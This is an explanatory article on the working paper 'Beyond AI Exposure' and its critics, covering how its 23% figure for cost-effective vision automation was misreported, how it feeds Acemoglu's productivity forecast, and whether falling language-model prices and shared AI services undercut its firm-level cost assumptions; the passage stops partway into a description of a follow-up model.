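# Criticisms of "Beyond AI Exposure" and Neil Thompson's replies on the pace of AI automation

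## What the paper claims and how it differs from estimates of AI exposure

*Beyond AI Exposure* is an economics working paper about how fast firms will replace human work with artificial intelligence. Maja Svanberg, Wensu Li, Martin Fleming, Brian Goehring and Neil Thompson released it in January 2024. It covers only computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Its best-known result is that, at the costs of the time, US firms would gain from automating visual tasks that account for only 23% of the wages they pay for such tasks. The authors concluded that AI would displace workers substantially but gradually.

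Thompson, the corresponding author, directs MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies what drives AI and how it will affect work, growth and science. He told the audience at Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026) that the group has about 110 researchers, roughly half economists and half computer scientists and engineers.

Most earlier research on AI and jobs estimated what AI could do. Economists scored work tasks by how well they matched the abilities of current systems. The resulting measure, called AI exposure, shows which tasks AI could perform or speed up, but not whether a firm would pay for it. Svanberg and colleagues wanted to know how fast firms would act on that potential, because the harm from automation depends on its speed. Workers moved from farms to factories over generations, and the economy adjusted. The same change in a few years would be enormously disruptive.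 Thompson has kept to this view as AI has improved. Saccocio and Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argue that firms will hand work to AI once it costs less than a person, regardless of what a demonstration shows it can do.

### How a task comes to count

A task has to pass two tests. First, it must be a vision task, one that consists of looking at something and judging it, such as checking products for defects. The team worked from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 19,265 tasks and links them to 2,087 broader work activities. Many O*NET entries bundle several skills, so the team treated each pairing of a task with an activity as a separate task. For example, one entry covers both operating an ultrasound machine and interpreting its images, but only the interpreting counts as a vision task.

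Reading every pairing by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers first picked out 190 activities that suggested visual judgment, which left 1,922 pairings. They read those and kept 420, of which 414 occur in US non-farm businesses.

Some of the exclusions are debatable. The team left out driving and flying because a vision system would be only one part of a very complicated machine. It also left out checking costumes under stage lights, because every production needs new standards, and reading gauges that a firm could more cheaply replace with a digital sensor. Leaving out driving probably affects the totals most, given how many people drive for a living.

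The second test is cost. A task is economically attractive when an AI system could do it for less than the workers now doing it cost their employer. To make this a pure comparison of costs, the team held quality equal. It surveyed people familiar with each job about the worst error rate a worker could have and still count as qualified, and then estimated the cost of a system that would do as well. Written out, task *j* in firm *i* counts when

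*T*(*j*) is true and *C*machine(*i*, *j*) < *C*human(*i*, *j*),

where *T* marks a vision task and the two *C*s are the costs of the system and of the labor over five years. The headline share is the labor cost of all the tasks that pass, divided by the labor cost of all vision tasks. Labor cost here means labor compensation, that is, wages plus benefits.

The cost test depends on the firm as well as the task. Much of the cost of a vision system is the fixed cost of building and maintaining it, while labor costs rise with every hour worked. A system's average cost therefore falls as a firm gives it more to do. The minimum viable scale is the amount of work at which that average cost drops to the cost of human labor. A bakery with five bakers is far below that scale for checking ingredients, and a large industrial bakery might be above it, but an exposure score would be the same for both.

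### The results and their denominators

Svanberg and colleagues report that 36% of jobs in US non-farm businesses include at least one vision task, and 8% include at least one that the employer would gain from automating. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of labor compensation, and those that are economically attractive to automate account for about 0.4%.

Visual work makes up between 2% and 30% of an occupation, so a job with a single vision task counts in full toward the 36% but only slightly toward the 1.6%. "Beyond AI Exposure" therefore treats the pay figures as more relevant. Of every $1,000 that these businesses spend on pay and benefits, about $16 goes to vision tasks, and a little under $4 of that goes to work that a vision system would do more cheaply.

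Confusingly, 23% appears in both sets of results. The 8% of jobs are 23% of the 36%, and the 0.4% of compensation is 23% of the 1.6%. (Dividing the rounded figures gives 22% and 25%.) The 23% in the paper's abstract refers to compensation.

### How the 23% went wrong in the retelling

Press coverage reported a share of pay as a share of workers. In the Bloomberg story *AI far too expensive to replace humans in most jobs*, Rai (2024) wrote that firms could effectively supplant "only 23% of workers, measured in terms of dollar wages". The Star in Malaysia ran the same text under the title *Humans still cheaper than AI in vast majority of jobs, MIT finds*.

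MIT's own publicity contains a similar error. MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact*, the press release from Thompson's laboratory, correctly describes the 23% as a share of wages for vision tasks, but in the next sentence calls it "one-fourth of the jobs where vision is a key component". The subheading of MIT IDE's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor* (2024) refers to AI displacing a quarter of "potential tasks–and jobs". The Decoder's *Visual AI may change the job market slower than expected* equates the 8% of jobs with 23% of visual tasks, which mixes up the two sets of results.

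The model in "Beyond AI Exposure" does not imply that anyone will lose a whole job. An employer who automates a baker's inspection of ingredients still needs someone to bake. The 8% figure is the share of jobs in which at least one such task could be automated.

The claim that humans are cheaper in most jobs fails for a different reason, which is that the model compares costs only for vision tasks. Of 100 typical jobs, 64 have no vision task, 28 have at least one but none worth automating, and 8 have at least one worth automating. The evidence that people are cheaper therefore covers only the visual tasks in 28 of the 100 jobs. CNN's report, which MIT News excerpts, was more accurate because it limited the claim to jobs "previously identified as vulnerable to AI". That holds for 28 of the 36 exposed jobs, provided "AI" means computer vision.

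The 0.4% figure is small partly because visual tasks are a small part of what employers pay for. Quoting it as the total effect of AI on work would be as wrong as the headlines, but in the opposite direction.

Rai's account also differs from the working paper on the number of tasks. Rai says the researchers collected data on about 1,000 visually assisted tasks across 800 occupations, found 3% of them worth automating and thought this might reach 40% by 2030. The working paper's survey covers a little over 400 tasks, and Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a later summary by members of the team, gives 414. Rai does not explain the difference. The 3% and 40% figures may come from another draft or another way of counting, so they are best left out of comparisons with the published results.

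### What exposure estimates count

The exposure study Svanberg and colleagues mainly had in mind is "GPTs are GPTs" (2023) by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, later published in *Science*. It concerns large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. A task counts as exposed if such a model, or software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half with no loss of quality. According to the Brookings summary, about 80% of US workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half.

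The halving test doesn't account for the cost of the tool. A tool that saves a clerk half an hour can pass even if it costs more than the clerk earns in that time. The test also doesn't require the tool to do the task without a person. If a report that took two hours now takes fifty minutes, the task counts as exposed, even though someone still has to spend fifty minutes on it.

The other famous number is from March 2023, when Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, estimated that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. If AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four people, that would add one job to the total, although all four might keep their positions.

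Svanberg and colleagues criticized research on AI exposure for two reasons. First, they wrote that nearly all exposure measures are vague about when automation will happen and how far it will go, because the measures rest on the similarity between tasks and AI abilities. The one exception they knew of, a 2023 report from the consultancy McKinsey, put adoption anywhere between 4% and 55%, a range too wide to offer much guidance for policy. Thompson told MIT IDE that the exposure approach "assumes that all tasks that can be automated, will be". Second, they said that exposure measures lump together full automation, which is more likely to put people out of work, and partial automation, where AI does some of a task and people do the rest.

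Defenders of exposure research have a good reply on timing: the studies never claimed to forecast adoption. Eloundou and colleagues say in their abstract that they make no predictions about when firms will take up the models. Brookings' *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* treats exposure measures as signals of where effects are likely to appear first. Thompson's charge is fair against the many people who read "80% of workers" as a forecast, but it overstates what Eloundou and colleagues assumed.

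The limitation is still real, and researchers outside Thompson's group see it too. In their research review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) conclude that the prevailing measures assess whether automation is feasible but leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely automation is and how fast it happens.

The complaint about full and partial automation is the stronger one, since the halving test cannot distinguish between them. But the 2024 paper leaves out partial automation. It assumes that a machine either takes over a whole task at the standard of a qualified worker or leaves the task as it is. That suits a study of displacement, but it misses much of what firms intend to do with AI. The paper cites an IBM survey in which 83% of executives expected AI to augment workers rather than replace them. Thompson, Fleming and others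 have since written a follow-up that allows for partial automation. According to Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?*, it puts the share of US labor compensation attractive for automation by computer vision at less than 4%. If the exact figure is anywhere near 4%, it is larger than the 1.6% that the first paper counted as visual work in total, so the two results presumably rest on different lists of tasks.

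Svanberg and colleagues ran one test of whether adding cost makes a measure better at predicting what happens to workers. Frank, Ahn and Moro had earlier checked how well various exposure scores matched the risk of unemployment across US occupations. Svanberg and colleagues repeated the exercise for 2010 to 2020 with two variables of their own: the share of vision tasks in an occupational group, and how close those tasks were to being economically attractive. Together, the two variables explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk. The best of the older measures, by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, explained 10.7% with a single variable.

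Computer vision alone does as well as measures of automation in general, which is notable. But the result is weak evidence that cost is important, because the lead is 0.2 percentage points and the team did not report how much the cost variable contributed by itself.

### Newer measures that bring in cost

Since 2024 the line between exposure and economic attractiveness has blurred, because some newer measures include cost in some form.

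A different MIT team built the Iceberg Index with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The index simulates all 151 million US workers, each with an occupation, a location and a set of skills, and compares more than 32,000 skills with what current AI systems can do. According to Smith's Fortune article *MIT report* (2025), the team found that AI could take over tasks worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. The adoption visible so far, mostly in coding and other technology work, corresponds to 2.2% of wages.

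Smith adds that the index counts work AI can do at a cost competitive with or below that of human labor. If so, the 11.7% figure is more comparable to the 2024 paper's 0.4% than to an ordinary exposure score, and it is almost thirty times as large as the 0.4%. Most of the difference could come from the range of work covered, since the index includes office and administrative tasks across finance, health care and professional services. But Smith does not describe how the team priced the AI systems, and pricing such systems was the main contribution of Svanberg and colleagues. Smith also notes that the 11.7% figure has no timetable.

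*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) includes cost in its definition of exposure. A task is exposed if current technology can take over a meaningful part of it at sufficient quality and reliability and at "effective cost". The paper rates tasks on four levels. At level 0, there is no credible way to shift work away from people. At level 1, technology helps but does not much reduce the labor needed. At level 2, a fair part of the task can move to machines while people remain central, and at level 3, most of it can. Levels 2 and 3 count as exposed.

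The results range from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Local conditions make a large difference. In low-income countries, 43.2% of task classifications change from exposed under US conditions to unexposed under local ones. Thompson makes the same argument about firms, that what a technology can do in one setting is a poor guide to what is profitable in another. The country scores also have some outside support, since they predicted firms' use of production technology better than fixed industry scores did in 11 of 12 countries.

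The Atlas assesses cost very differently. Garg and colleagues used a language model to classify each of 18,797 tasks for each of 124 countries, so "effective cost" comes from the model's classifications rather than a calculation based on salaries and engineering bills. The Atlas also covers robots and ordinary software, not just AI. Garg and colleagues state that they measure what is feasible under current conditions, not adoption.

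| Estimate | Figure | What the figure counts | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svanberg and colleagues | 23% | Labor compensation for vision tasks in US non-farm businesses | A vision system does the whole task for less than the workers cost |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 80% and 19% | US workers with at least a tenth, or at least half, of their tasks affected | A language model, or software built on one, halves the time a task takes |
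| Briggs and Kodnani | 300 million | Full-time-equivalent jobs worldwide | Generative AI could do the work |
| Iceberg Index, as reported by Smith | 11.7% | US wages | AI can do the work at a competitive cost |
| Garg and colleagues | 3.3% to 61.6% | Work tasks, country by country | Any current technology can take over a meaningful part at effective cost |

The 80% and 23% figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that cost removes most of the threat. The 80% is the share of workers whom language models might affect, and a worker can be included because of a tenth of their tasks. The 23% is a share of the dollars that firms spend on visual work. Converting one figure into the other would require knowing the pay attached to each exposed language task and the price of a system good enough to do it.

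The only comparison here that isolates the effect of cost is within the 2024 paper. It covers the same 414 tasks and the same payroll before and after testing whether the system would pay for itself. Cost rules out automating work that accounts for 77% of that payroll.

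## Does a result about computer vision apply to language models that keep getting cheaper?

Vision tasks account for only 1.6% of US labor compensation, so any conclusion about AI in general has to come from extrapolation. Svanberg and colleagues do extrapolate. They expect the economics they found in computer vision to be "broadly applicable", including to language models. Their paper and the summary that members of the team wrote for Brookings together suggest this argument:

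1. Most uses of AI need costly customization before a firm can rely on them.
2. Language models need it too, so their economics resemble those of vision systems.
3. The total cost of a customized system falls slowly, even when parts of it become cheap.
4. AI of every kind will therefore automate work slowly.

"Beyond AI Exposure" draws a broad conclusion from a narrow base, computer vision. The Decoder noted that the study covered only visual tasks and contrasted it with studies of language models that predict far greater disruption. When MIT IDE asked Thompson in January 2024 whether the focus on vision limited the study, he answered, "In some ways, yes." He said that the costs of vision systems were better understood, and that the team could next ask how language models would differ. In an online discussion, one defender of the paper considered its method the state of the art for estimating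 adoption by firms and agreed that applying it to language models would be useful.

### The last mile

"Beyond AI Exposure" accounts for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Its cost formula assumes that a firm starts from one, then pays to collect examples of its own task, fine-tune the model on them (train it further), and employ engineers to build and maintain the system. The Brookings article calls this work the "last mile". Svanberg and colleagues draw a comparison with databases, which are useful almost everywhere but often need expensive tailoring.

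They give two reasons why better foundation models are unlikely to make this work unnecessary. The first is that the models' developers lack the data. Much of the visual work people do is never recorded on camera, and firms may not share the recordings that exist. In one of the team's case studies, a maker of industrial parts wanted a system to identify replacement parts from customers' photos of broken ones. Developers of general models were unlikely to have labeled pictures of everything that firm makes, let alone every other firm's products.

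This is a good argument about training data, but a firm can also supply information when it uses a model. For example, it can attach a product catalog to a request without retraining the model. The catalog might be enough to identify a broken part. Attached information would help less with a judgment that nobody has written down or photographed, such as whether a batch of dough looks wrong.

The other reason is that progress in foundation models might slow, because even small improvements in vision models would require huge increases in spending. For language models, the claim about spending has been more accurate than the claim about progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which Thompson co-wrote, found that the cost of running the best available model on three standard tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. But scores also rose greatly. Higher spending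 was associated with roughly half of the improvement on a test of difficult science questions, and with much less of it on tests of mathematics and software engineering.

Svanberg and colleagues also acknowledge that language differs from vision in ways that make customization cheaper. Language models apply what they have learned to new settings much more easily than vision models do, perhaps because their training data covers more of what people do and because they learn better from unlabeled data. When a language model does need fine-tuning, many firms already have the text for it in customer-support chats, emails and internal guides. The researchers still expect firms to need fine-tuning for specialized knowledge, such as the details of their own products, but they leave the question of how often to future research.

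How well the vision result applies to language models depends heavily on how many language tasks need fine-tuning. It would be a reasonable guide if nine in ten did, but a poor one if only one in ten did. The Brookings article asserts that vision models are similar enough to language models to have similar economic effects, but it offers no measurement of this. It also says the team studied vision partly because the economics of language models were not yet well understood, which is a reason to be cautious about the similarity.

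### How the 23% became a forecast for all AI

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used the vision result in a forecast for the whole economy. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, estimates the productivity gain from AI by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. He explained his figures in an interview for Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI* (2024), a report from that June on whether spending on AI would pay off. The calculation is:

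19.9% of tasks exposed × 23% worth automating ≈ 4.6% of tasks affected

4.6% of tasks × about 14% saved on each ≈ 0.66% higher productivity

The exposure figure comes from Eloundou and colleagues, and the 23% comes from the vision paper. Acemoglu took an average saving of 27% on labor from two studies of workers using AI. Labor is only part of the cost of production, so the overall saving is smaller, and his result implies about 14%. After adjusting for tasks that are hard to learn, he estimated a productivity gain of 0.53% over ten years and a rise in GDP of about 0.9%.

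Without the 23% figure from computer vision, the same multiplication would give a productivity gain of about 2.9% before the adjustment for hard tasks. Acemoglu gave no separate reason in the interview for thinking that the share would be the same for language models. He also described the 23% as the share of tasks that firms could automate cost-effectively "within 10 years". But the paper's 23% is the share at the costs of the time, and in its simulations the share rises as costs fall.

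The two halves of the calculation also concern different kinds of automation. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay critical of the forecast, traces the 4.6% to the same sources and points out that the savings come from experiments that gave workers AI tools. Those experiments measured partial automation, whereas the 23% is about systems that fully automate a task and are expensive to build. A firm may not need to build such a system to get the savings found in the experiments.

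Acemoglu's framework can take different numbers. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies it to generative AI, using more recent studies of which tasks the tools suit and what happened at businesses that adopted them.

Joseph Briggs, one of the economists behind the estimate of 300 million exposed jobs, answered Acemoglu in the same Goldman Sachs report. He objected that costs would fall, and did not discuss whether vision is a good stand-in for language. He was "very sympathetic" to the view that automating many exposed tasks does not pay today and might not within ten years. But he argued that new technologies tend to get cheaper quickly, and he expected each further use to cost very little once developers had built the applications. He therefore assumed that AI would automate 25% of all work tasks after full adoption,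 more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6%.

Briggs put the ten-year productivity gain at 9.2%, and Acemoglu put it at 0.53%. The 23% figure is only one cause of that gap. Briggs also counted the gains when displaced workers move to new jobs and when AI creates new tasks, which Acemoglu left out. Briggs says those gains and the difference in the share of tasks automated explain over 80% of the gap. The two economists also disagree less about the share of tasks automated than it appears, because Acemoglu's 4.6% is for the next ten years and Briggs's 25% has no fixed date.

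Acemoglu replied "Absolutely" when asked whether AI would improve and become cheaper as earlier technologies had. But he doubted that more data and computing power would speed this up as much as the industry expected. Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, doubted that costs would ever fall enough to make automating a large share of tasks affordable.

### How fast costs have to fall

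Svanberg and colleagues had already simulated falling costs. They reduced the total cost of a vision system by the same percentage every year from 2022 and kept the rest of their model fixed. If costs fall by 50% a year, the tasks worth automating account for half of vision-task compensation by 2026, although people remain cheaper for some tasks even in 2042. If costs fall by 10% a year, the share is still below half in 2042.

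Four years of 50% cuts make a system sixteen times cheaper and raise the share worth automating from 23% to about 50%, a gain of about seven percentage points for each halving. If costs fell 20% a year, which the authors call rapid, the same reduction would take about twelve years. The gains come slowly because work is so scattered that each cut makes automation worthwhile only for somewhat smaller firms and somewhat rarer tasks, while many firms are still too small and many tasks too rare.

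The price of using language models has fallen faster than the total cost in any of these simulations. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from prices between April 2024 and November 2025 that the cost of reaching a given score fell roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year, or 80% to 90%. At that rate, a price drops sixteenfold in less than two years. They attribute about a 3-fold annual fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

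*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the same very rough range of 5-fold to 10-fold. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The newer figures are more useful for estimating the cost of work because the earlier analysis did not account for reasoning models. These models produce long chains of intermediate steps, so each answer can cost more even if each token (a short piece of text) costs less.

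Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported, using data from the financial technology company Ramp, that the effective price firms pay for tokens fell by 41% between March and early September 2026. In October, Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, also described prices as falling sharply, but noted that no single token price captures all activity.

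| Source | What became cheaper | Period | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svanberg and colleagues, fastest simulation | A complete vision system | From 2022 | 2-fold a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given score on difficult science questions | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3-fold a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given score on competition mathematics | April 2024 to November 2025 | 11.7-fold a year |
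| Gundlach and colleagues | A given score on software engineering | April 2024 to November 2025 | 4.7-fold a year, but very uncertain |
| Epoch AI | About 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | April to December 2025 | About 3-fold in eight months |
| Roytburg | The tokens firms buy | March to September 2026 | 41% in about six months |

The software figure is based on only 13 data points, and its margin of error is wide enough to include no fall. Prices also fell unevenly. On the science test, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI adds that the trend may slow, since models below a certain size probably cannot be generally capable. Benchmark scores may also overstate the ability of small models that developers have trained to imitate larger ones.

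Prices fell this fast for a fixed level of performance, while the best models became more expensive to run because they use far more computing to reach higher levels. The fixed level is usually more relevant to automation. "Beyond AI Exposure" estimates the cost of matching a qualified worker, and that standard does not rise whenever a company releases a better model. An AI system might be far too expensive when it first meets the standard and affordable two years later. Covello's doubts about costs look weak against this evidence, at least for tasks that AI can already do well.

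### The bottleneck reply

Svanberg and colleagues anticipated the argument that cheaper computing will speed up automation. They argue that a firm also has to pay for data and engineers, and that whichever of these costs falls most slowly will determine how quickly automation spreads.

Suppose a system costs $100,000, of which computing is 10%. If the price of computing falls by 90%, the total drops by only 9%, to $91,000. A second fall of 90% saves another $900, or about 1%. The total never goes below $90,000, however cheap computing becomes.

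In the vision model, computing can be an even smaller share of the cost. "Beyond AI Exposure" prices computing at $0.40 per hour of use and assumes that a machine needs no more hours than the person it replaces. Computing for one full-time employee's visual work therefore costs at most $800 a year. The engineers who maintain the system cost nearly $243,000 a year, so even free computing would barely change the 23%.

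So the falling price of language models doesn't refute the estimate for custom vision systems. For costs to fall as they do in the simulation with 50% annual cuts, data and engineering would have to get cheaper at a similar rate, and token prices are not evidence that they have. But this reply only works where a firm has to build its own system. When a firm buys access to a finished model, the supplier has already paid for the training data and most of the engineering, so the price of a token covers much more than computing.

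### When a firm does not need a custom system

The 2024 paper came closest to this situation in its "bare-bones" scenario. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a foundation model was already almost good enough for the task, data and computing were free, and the firm needed only a small engineering team. The share of vision compensation worth automating rose to 49%. Even then, each firm had to pay its own team for every task, which would cost far more than many small employers could save.

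By November 2026 Thompson was treating language models as a different case. Saccocio and Thompson write that firms can start using a general-purpose model, sold by the token, for far less than the price of their own vision system, so fixed costs are less of a barrier. This is a substantial concession, because fixed costs are the main reason the 23% share for vision tasks is so low. A corner bakery that can't afford a camera system to inspect its flour can still pay a few cents for a model to draft a reply to a supplier. Without a large fixed cost, there is little reason to expect the share for language tasks to be close to 23%, and Acemoglu's 4.6% figure loses much of its support.

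The concession could also apply to vision. If a general model can inspect photos well enough without fine-tuning, a firm can pay for those inspections by the token. "Beyond AI Exposure" says this would lower costs but is unlikely to be possible for most specialized work.

Saccocio and Thompson still hold that firms compare the full cost of AI with the cost of a person, but they now emphasize the cost of mistakes. In their group's tests on text-based tasks, the most capable models produced work that was usable without changes about two-thirds of the time. Firms therefore have to find out where they can trust AI, and pay people to review its work or do the rest. Saccocio and Thompson call this "part of the real cost of AI", and write that getting from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step.

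In an invented example, a batch of work costs $100 when people do it. A model does it for $5 in tokens, a person checks everything for $20, and a third of the work has to be redone by hand for $33, for a total of $58. If token prices fall by 90%, the total drops only to about $54, and the bottleneck is now the reviewers' time. If the model instead becomes reliable enough that only a tenth of the work needs redoing, the total falls to $35 with no change in token prices.

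The vision result is a poor guide here because review costs differ from engineering costs in two ways. Review costs grow with the amount of work, so a firm with a tenth as much work pays about a tenth as much for checking, and small firms are at less of a disadvantage, although finding out where to trust the model is still partly a fixed cost. More reliable models also need less review, so progress in AI directly reduces the cost that is holding automation back, whereas engineers' salaries do not fall just because a vision model makes fewer mistakes.

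The invented firm has not automated the task in the 2024 paper's sense, because people still do some of it, but it now pays for $53 of human work instead of $100. A measure that counts only complete replacement would show no effect on labor. Saccocio and Thompson describe AI as a collaborator on most tasks, so this kind of saving is important to their argument. They do not estimate how much language work is already cheaper to give to AI when the cost of checking is included.

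## Do the firm-level cost assumptions hold?

The 23% figure for vision tasks depends on what each firm would pay for a system of its own. Svanberg and colleagues add up that cost over five years, the service life that US government statistics give to custom software, and discount later years at 5%. With the symbols simplified, the formula is:

cost = *E* + *D* + *T* + the sum, for *t* = 0 to 4, of [(*M* + *D*) / 1.05ᵗ + (*R* + *T*) / (1.05 × 1.22)ᵗ]

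*E* is the cost of the engineers who build the system, *D* the cost of a set of training data, and *T* the cost of training on it. The firm buys new data and retrains every year because conditions change and the system becomes less accurate. *M* is the yearly cost of maintenance and *R* the yearly cost of running the system. The 1.22 accounts for computing getting cheaper each year.

### One forecasting project, 414 vision tasks

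"Beyond AI Exposure" takes its engineering costs from a single case study of an IBM project that used deep learning for forecasting. The system took six months and $1,765,000 to build, and cost $242,840 a year to maintain. Although the paper draws on 35 case studies for other data, it applies these two cost figures to every vision task, on the grounds that they reflect the engineering process and not the difficulty of the task.

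The cost of a forecasting project may not be a good guide to the cost of inspecting bread or baggage. Six outside engineers from IBM, at $40,000 a month each, also account for 82% of the building cost, while the client's own engineers cost less than $17,000 a month. At the client's rates, the same team would have cost about $925,000.

Svanberg and colleagues use a small bakery to show what such costs mean for a firm. Its five bakers earn $48,000 each, and checking ingredients makes up about 6% of their duties, so automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. The full model multiplies pay by 1.449 to include benefits, which raises the saving to about $21,000. Maintenance alone would cost more than eleven times that.

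The same inputs show how many bakers a firm would need to break even on engineering:

- Checking by one baker costs $48,000 × 1.449 × 0.06 ≈ $4,173 a year.
- Five years of payments, discounted at 5%, are worth 4.546 times one year's payment, so the saving per baker is about $18,970.
- Engineering in the base case costs $1,765,000 + ($242,840 × 4.546) ≈ $2,869,000.
- $2,869,000 ÷ $18,970 ≈ 151 bakers.

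In the bare-bones case, where a small team builds the system for $165,000 and maintains it for $122,840 a year, engineering costs about $723,000 and the break-even point is 38 bakers. These are calculations from the paper's inputs, not results that Svanberg and colleagues report. The base-case break-even point is also too low, because it leaves out data and computing costs. Using the client's rates instead of IBM's would lower it to about 107 bakers, still far more than most bakeries employ.

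### Changing the assumptions

Svanberg and colleagues tested how much their result depends on these inputs. They tried engineering costs at a fifth and at double their original estimate, data prices at half and at double, and system lives from two to ten years. They also varied the accuracy required, the price of computing and how often a firm retrains its system.

| Change to the base case | Share of vision-task compensation worth automating |
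|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much to the firm as the worker | 30% |
| Any one cost assumption at its low value | At most 33% |
| Free data and computing, and a small engineering team | 49% |
| One system per task for the whole US economy | 88% |

The objection that everything depends on one forecasting project is weaker than it looks, because even if that project cost five times too much, the share would rise by at most ten percentage points.

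But changing one cost at a time doesn't show how the costs combine. Cutting engineering costs to a fifth brings them to about $574,000 over five years, less than the $723,000 in the bare-bones case. Yet the share reaches no more than 33% with the cheaper engineering and 49% in the bare-bones case. Computing is a small expense, so most of the difference must come from free data. For many tasks, engineering and data are each expensive enough to rule out automation, so cutting only one of them achieves little. A firm that already has labeled images and can use a small team saves on both, unlike the firm in the base case.

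The test that doubles the system's value also covers several other objections. A vision system might let a factory add a night shift without hiring, or the model might assign too little pay to visual work. The model also leaves out taxes, which favor machines over labor. Each of these would have to more than double the value of automating a task to push the share much past 30%.

### Who buys the system

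Changing who buys the system makes the largest difference in the table. In the base case, every firm pays for its own system, even if other firms need the same one. Svanberg and colleagues find that almost no vision tasks are worth automating at a firm with 500 to 749 employees, which is the size of firm where the median employee works. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

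This fits with which firms were using AI at the time. In a 2023 study by McElheran and colleagues that the paper cites, fewer than 6% of US firms used AI-related technologies, but those firms accounted for 18% of employment.

AI-as-a-service, where one supplier sells the same system to many firms, removes the problem of size. Thirty-one bakeries with five bakers each would together pass the 151-baker mark. Each doubling of the labor that a system replaces adds roughly seven percentage points to the share, so getting from 23% to 88% would take about nine doublings, or a 500-fold increase. Sharing a system can produce an increase that large, but no plausible correction to an engineer's salary would have a comparable effect. The supplier doesn't need to serve the whole country, because most of the gain appears when firms in the same narrow industry share a system.

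Svanberg and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon, for three reasons:

- **Tasks differ between firms.** The occupational database groups reading X-rays with reading ultrasound images, but a system that finds broken bones may not find cancer. The paper admits that the error can also go the other way, since a doctor and a nurse may read the same X-ray and could share one system.
- **Firms hold the data.** A supplier needs examples from the places where people do the work, and firms may have good reasons to keep them private. Some industries have arranged to share data, as in a self-driving collaboration led by the chipmaker NVIDIA.
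- **Selling is slow and expensive.** Firms resist change, and so do workers whose tasks are at stake. The paper cites a sales blog that puts the success rate for selling business software as low as 20%. At that rate, a supplier would have to approach about 155 bakeries to sign up 31.

The third reason is weaker than the first two, because a sales blog is weak evidence and a bakery that refuses this year may buy later. Still, the 88% figure leaves out the cost of selling, so it is an upper limit on what suppliers could achieve at the costs of the time.

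To estimate the speed of this change, the team simulated annual growth of 5%, 10% and 20% in the amount of work available to each system. Substantial automation happens within a decade at 20% growth but takes decades at 5%. In the bakery example, going from 5 bakers to 151 would take about 19 years at 20% and 70 years at 5%.

Svanberg and colleagues call 20% growth "very rapid", which seems odd for a software business, because a supplier with one customer doubles its scale by signing a second of the same size. The rate is more reasonable as an average over all vision tasks, many of which may not attract a supplier for years. But they give no data on how fast such services have grown, so the simulations show the effect of each rate but not which rate is likely.

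### Weak points in the data

The cost of data rises with the accuracy required. In the paper's formula, halving the permitted error rate, say from 8% to 4%, multiplies the number of training examples needed by about 320.

The research behind that formula included no systems with accuracy above 95%, but about 40% of vision tasks need more than that, so the team extended the curve beyond its data for these tasks. A small error in the curve's exponent then greatly changes the estimated number of examples needed. Going from 95% to 99% accuracy takes about 670,000 times as many examples with the paper's exponent of 0.12, but only about 46,000 times as many with 0.15. Svanberg and colleagues tried curves from other studies and report no substantial change in their results, but in their discussion of limitations they say the choice of curve can have "more substantial effects".

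The accuracy requirements are rough as well. Each is an average of about nine survey answers from people recruited online. Respondents might have had only a vague idea of the acceptable error rate, or included mistakes from other parts of the job. For 33 tasks, the team found nobody familiar with the work and used the other tasks' average accuracy requirement, 92%.

The price of data also came from the survey. Respondents chose from options such as "cheap" and "very expensive", and the researchers converted these into dollars with their own formula. "Expensive" became $5.12 per image or label, and "very expensive" became about $15.63.

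The model also approximates how much of a worker's pay goes to each task. It bases each task's share on its importance to the job, not on how long it takes. A check that a baker makes once a week is therefore assigned as much pay as equally important work that fills every morning. The method spreads pay fairly evenly across tasks, so it probably understates the value of automating jobs that consist mostly of looking at things.

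The comparison with past unemployment does little to settle these doubts. The team's measures beat the best rival by only 0.2 percentage points. Few firms used AI between 2010 and 2020, so computer vision can't have caused much of the unemployment in those years. The measures more likely reflect something else about jobs that involve visual checking, such as their exposure to older kinds of automation.

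### Letting firms automate part of a task

Four of the paper's five authors have since worked on a successor, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which drops the all-or-nothing choice. In its model, a firm chooses how accurate a system to buy. Good accuracy may be cheap while near-perfect accuracy is very expensive, so a firm may do best by buying a less accurate system and letting people finish the work.

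The model measures visual work by how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose a worker has to sort an item into one of eight equally likely categories, which takes three yes-or-no decisions. If AI narrows the choice to two categories, one decision remains, and the model counts two-thirds of the labor as saved. In general:

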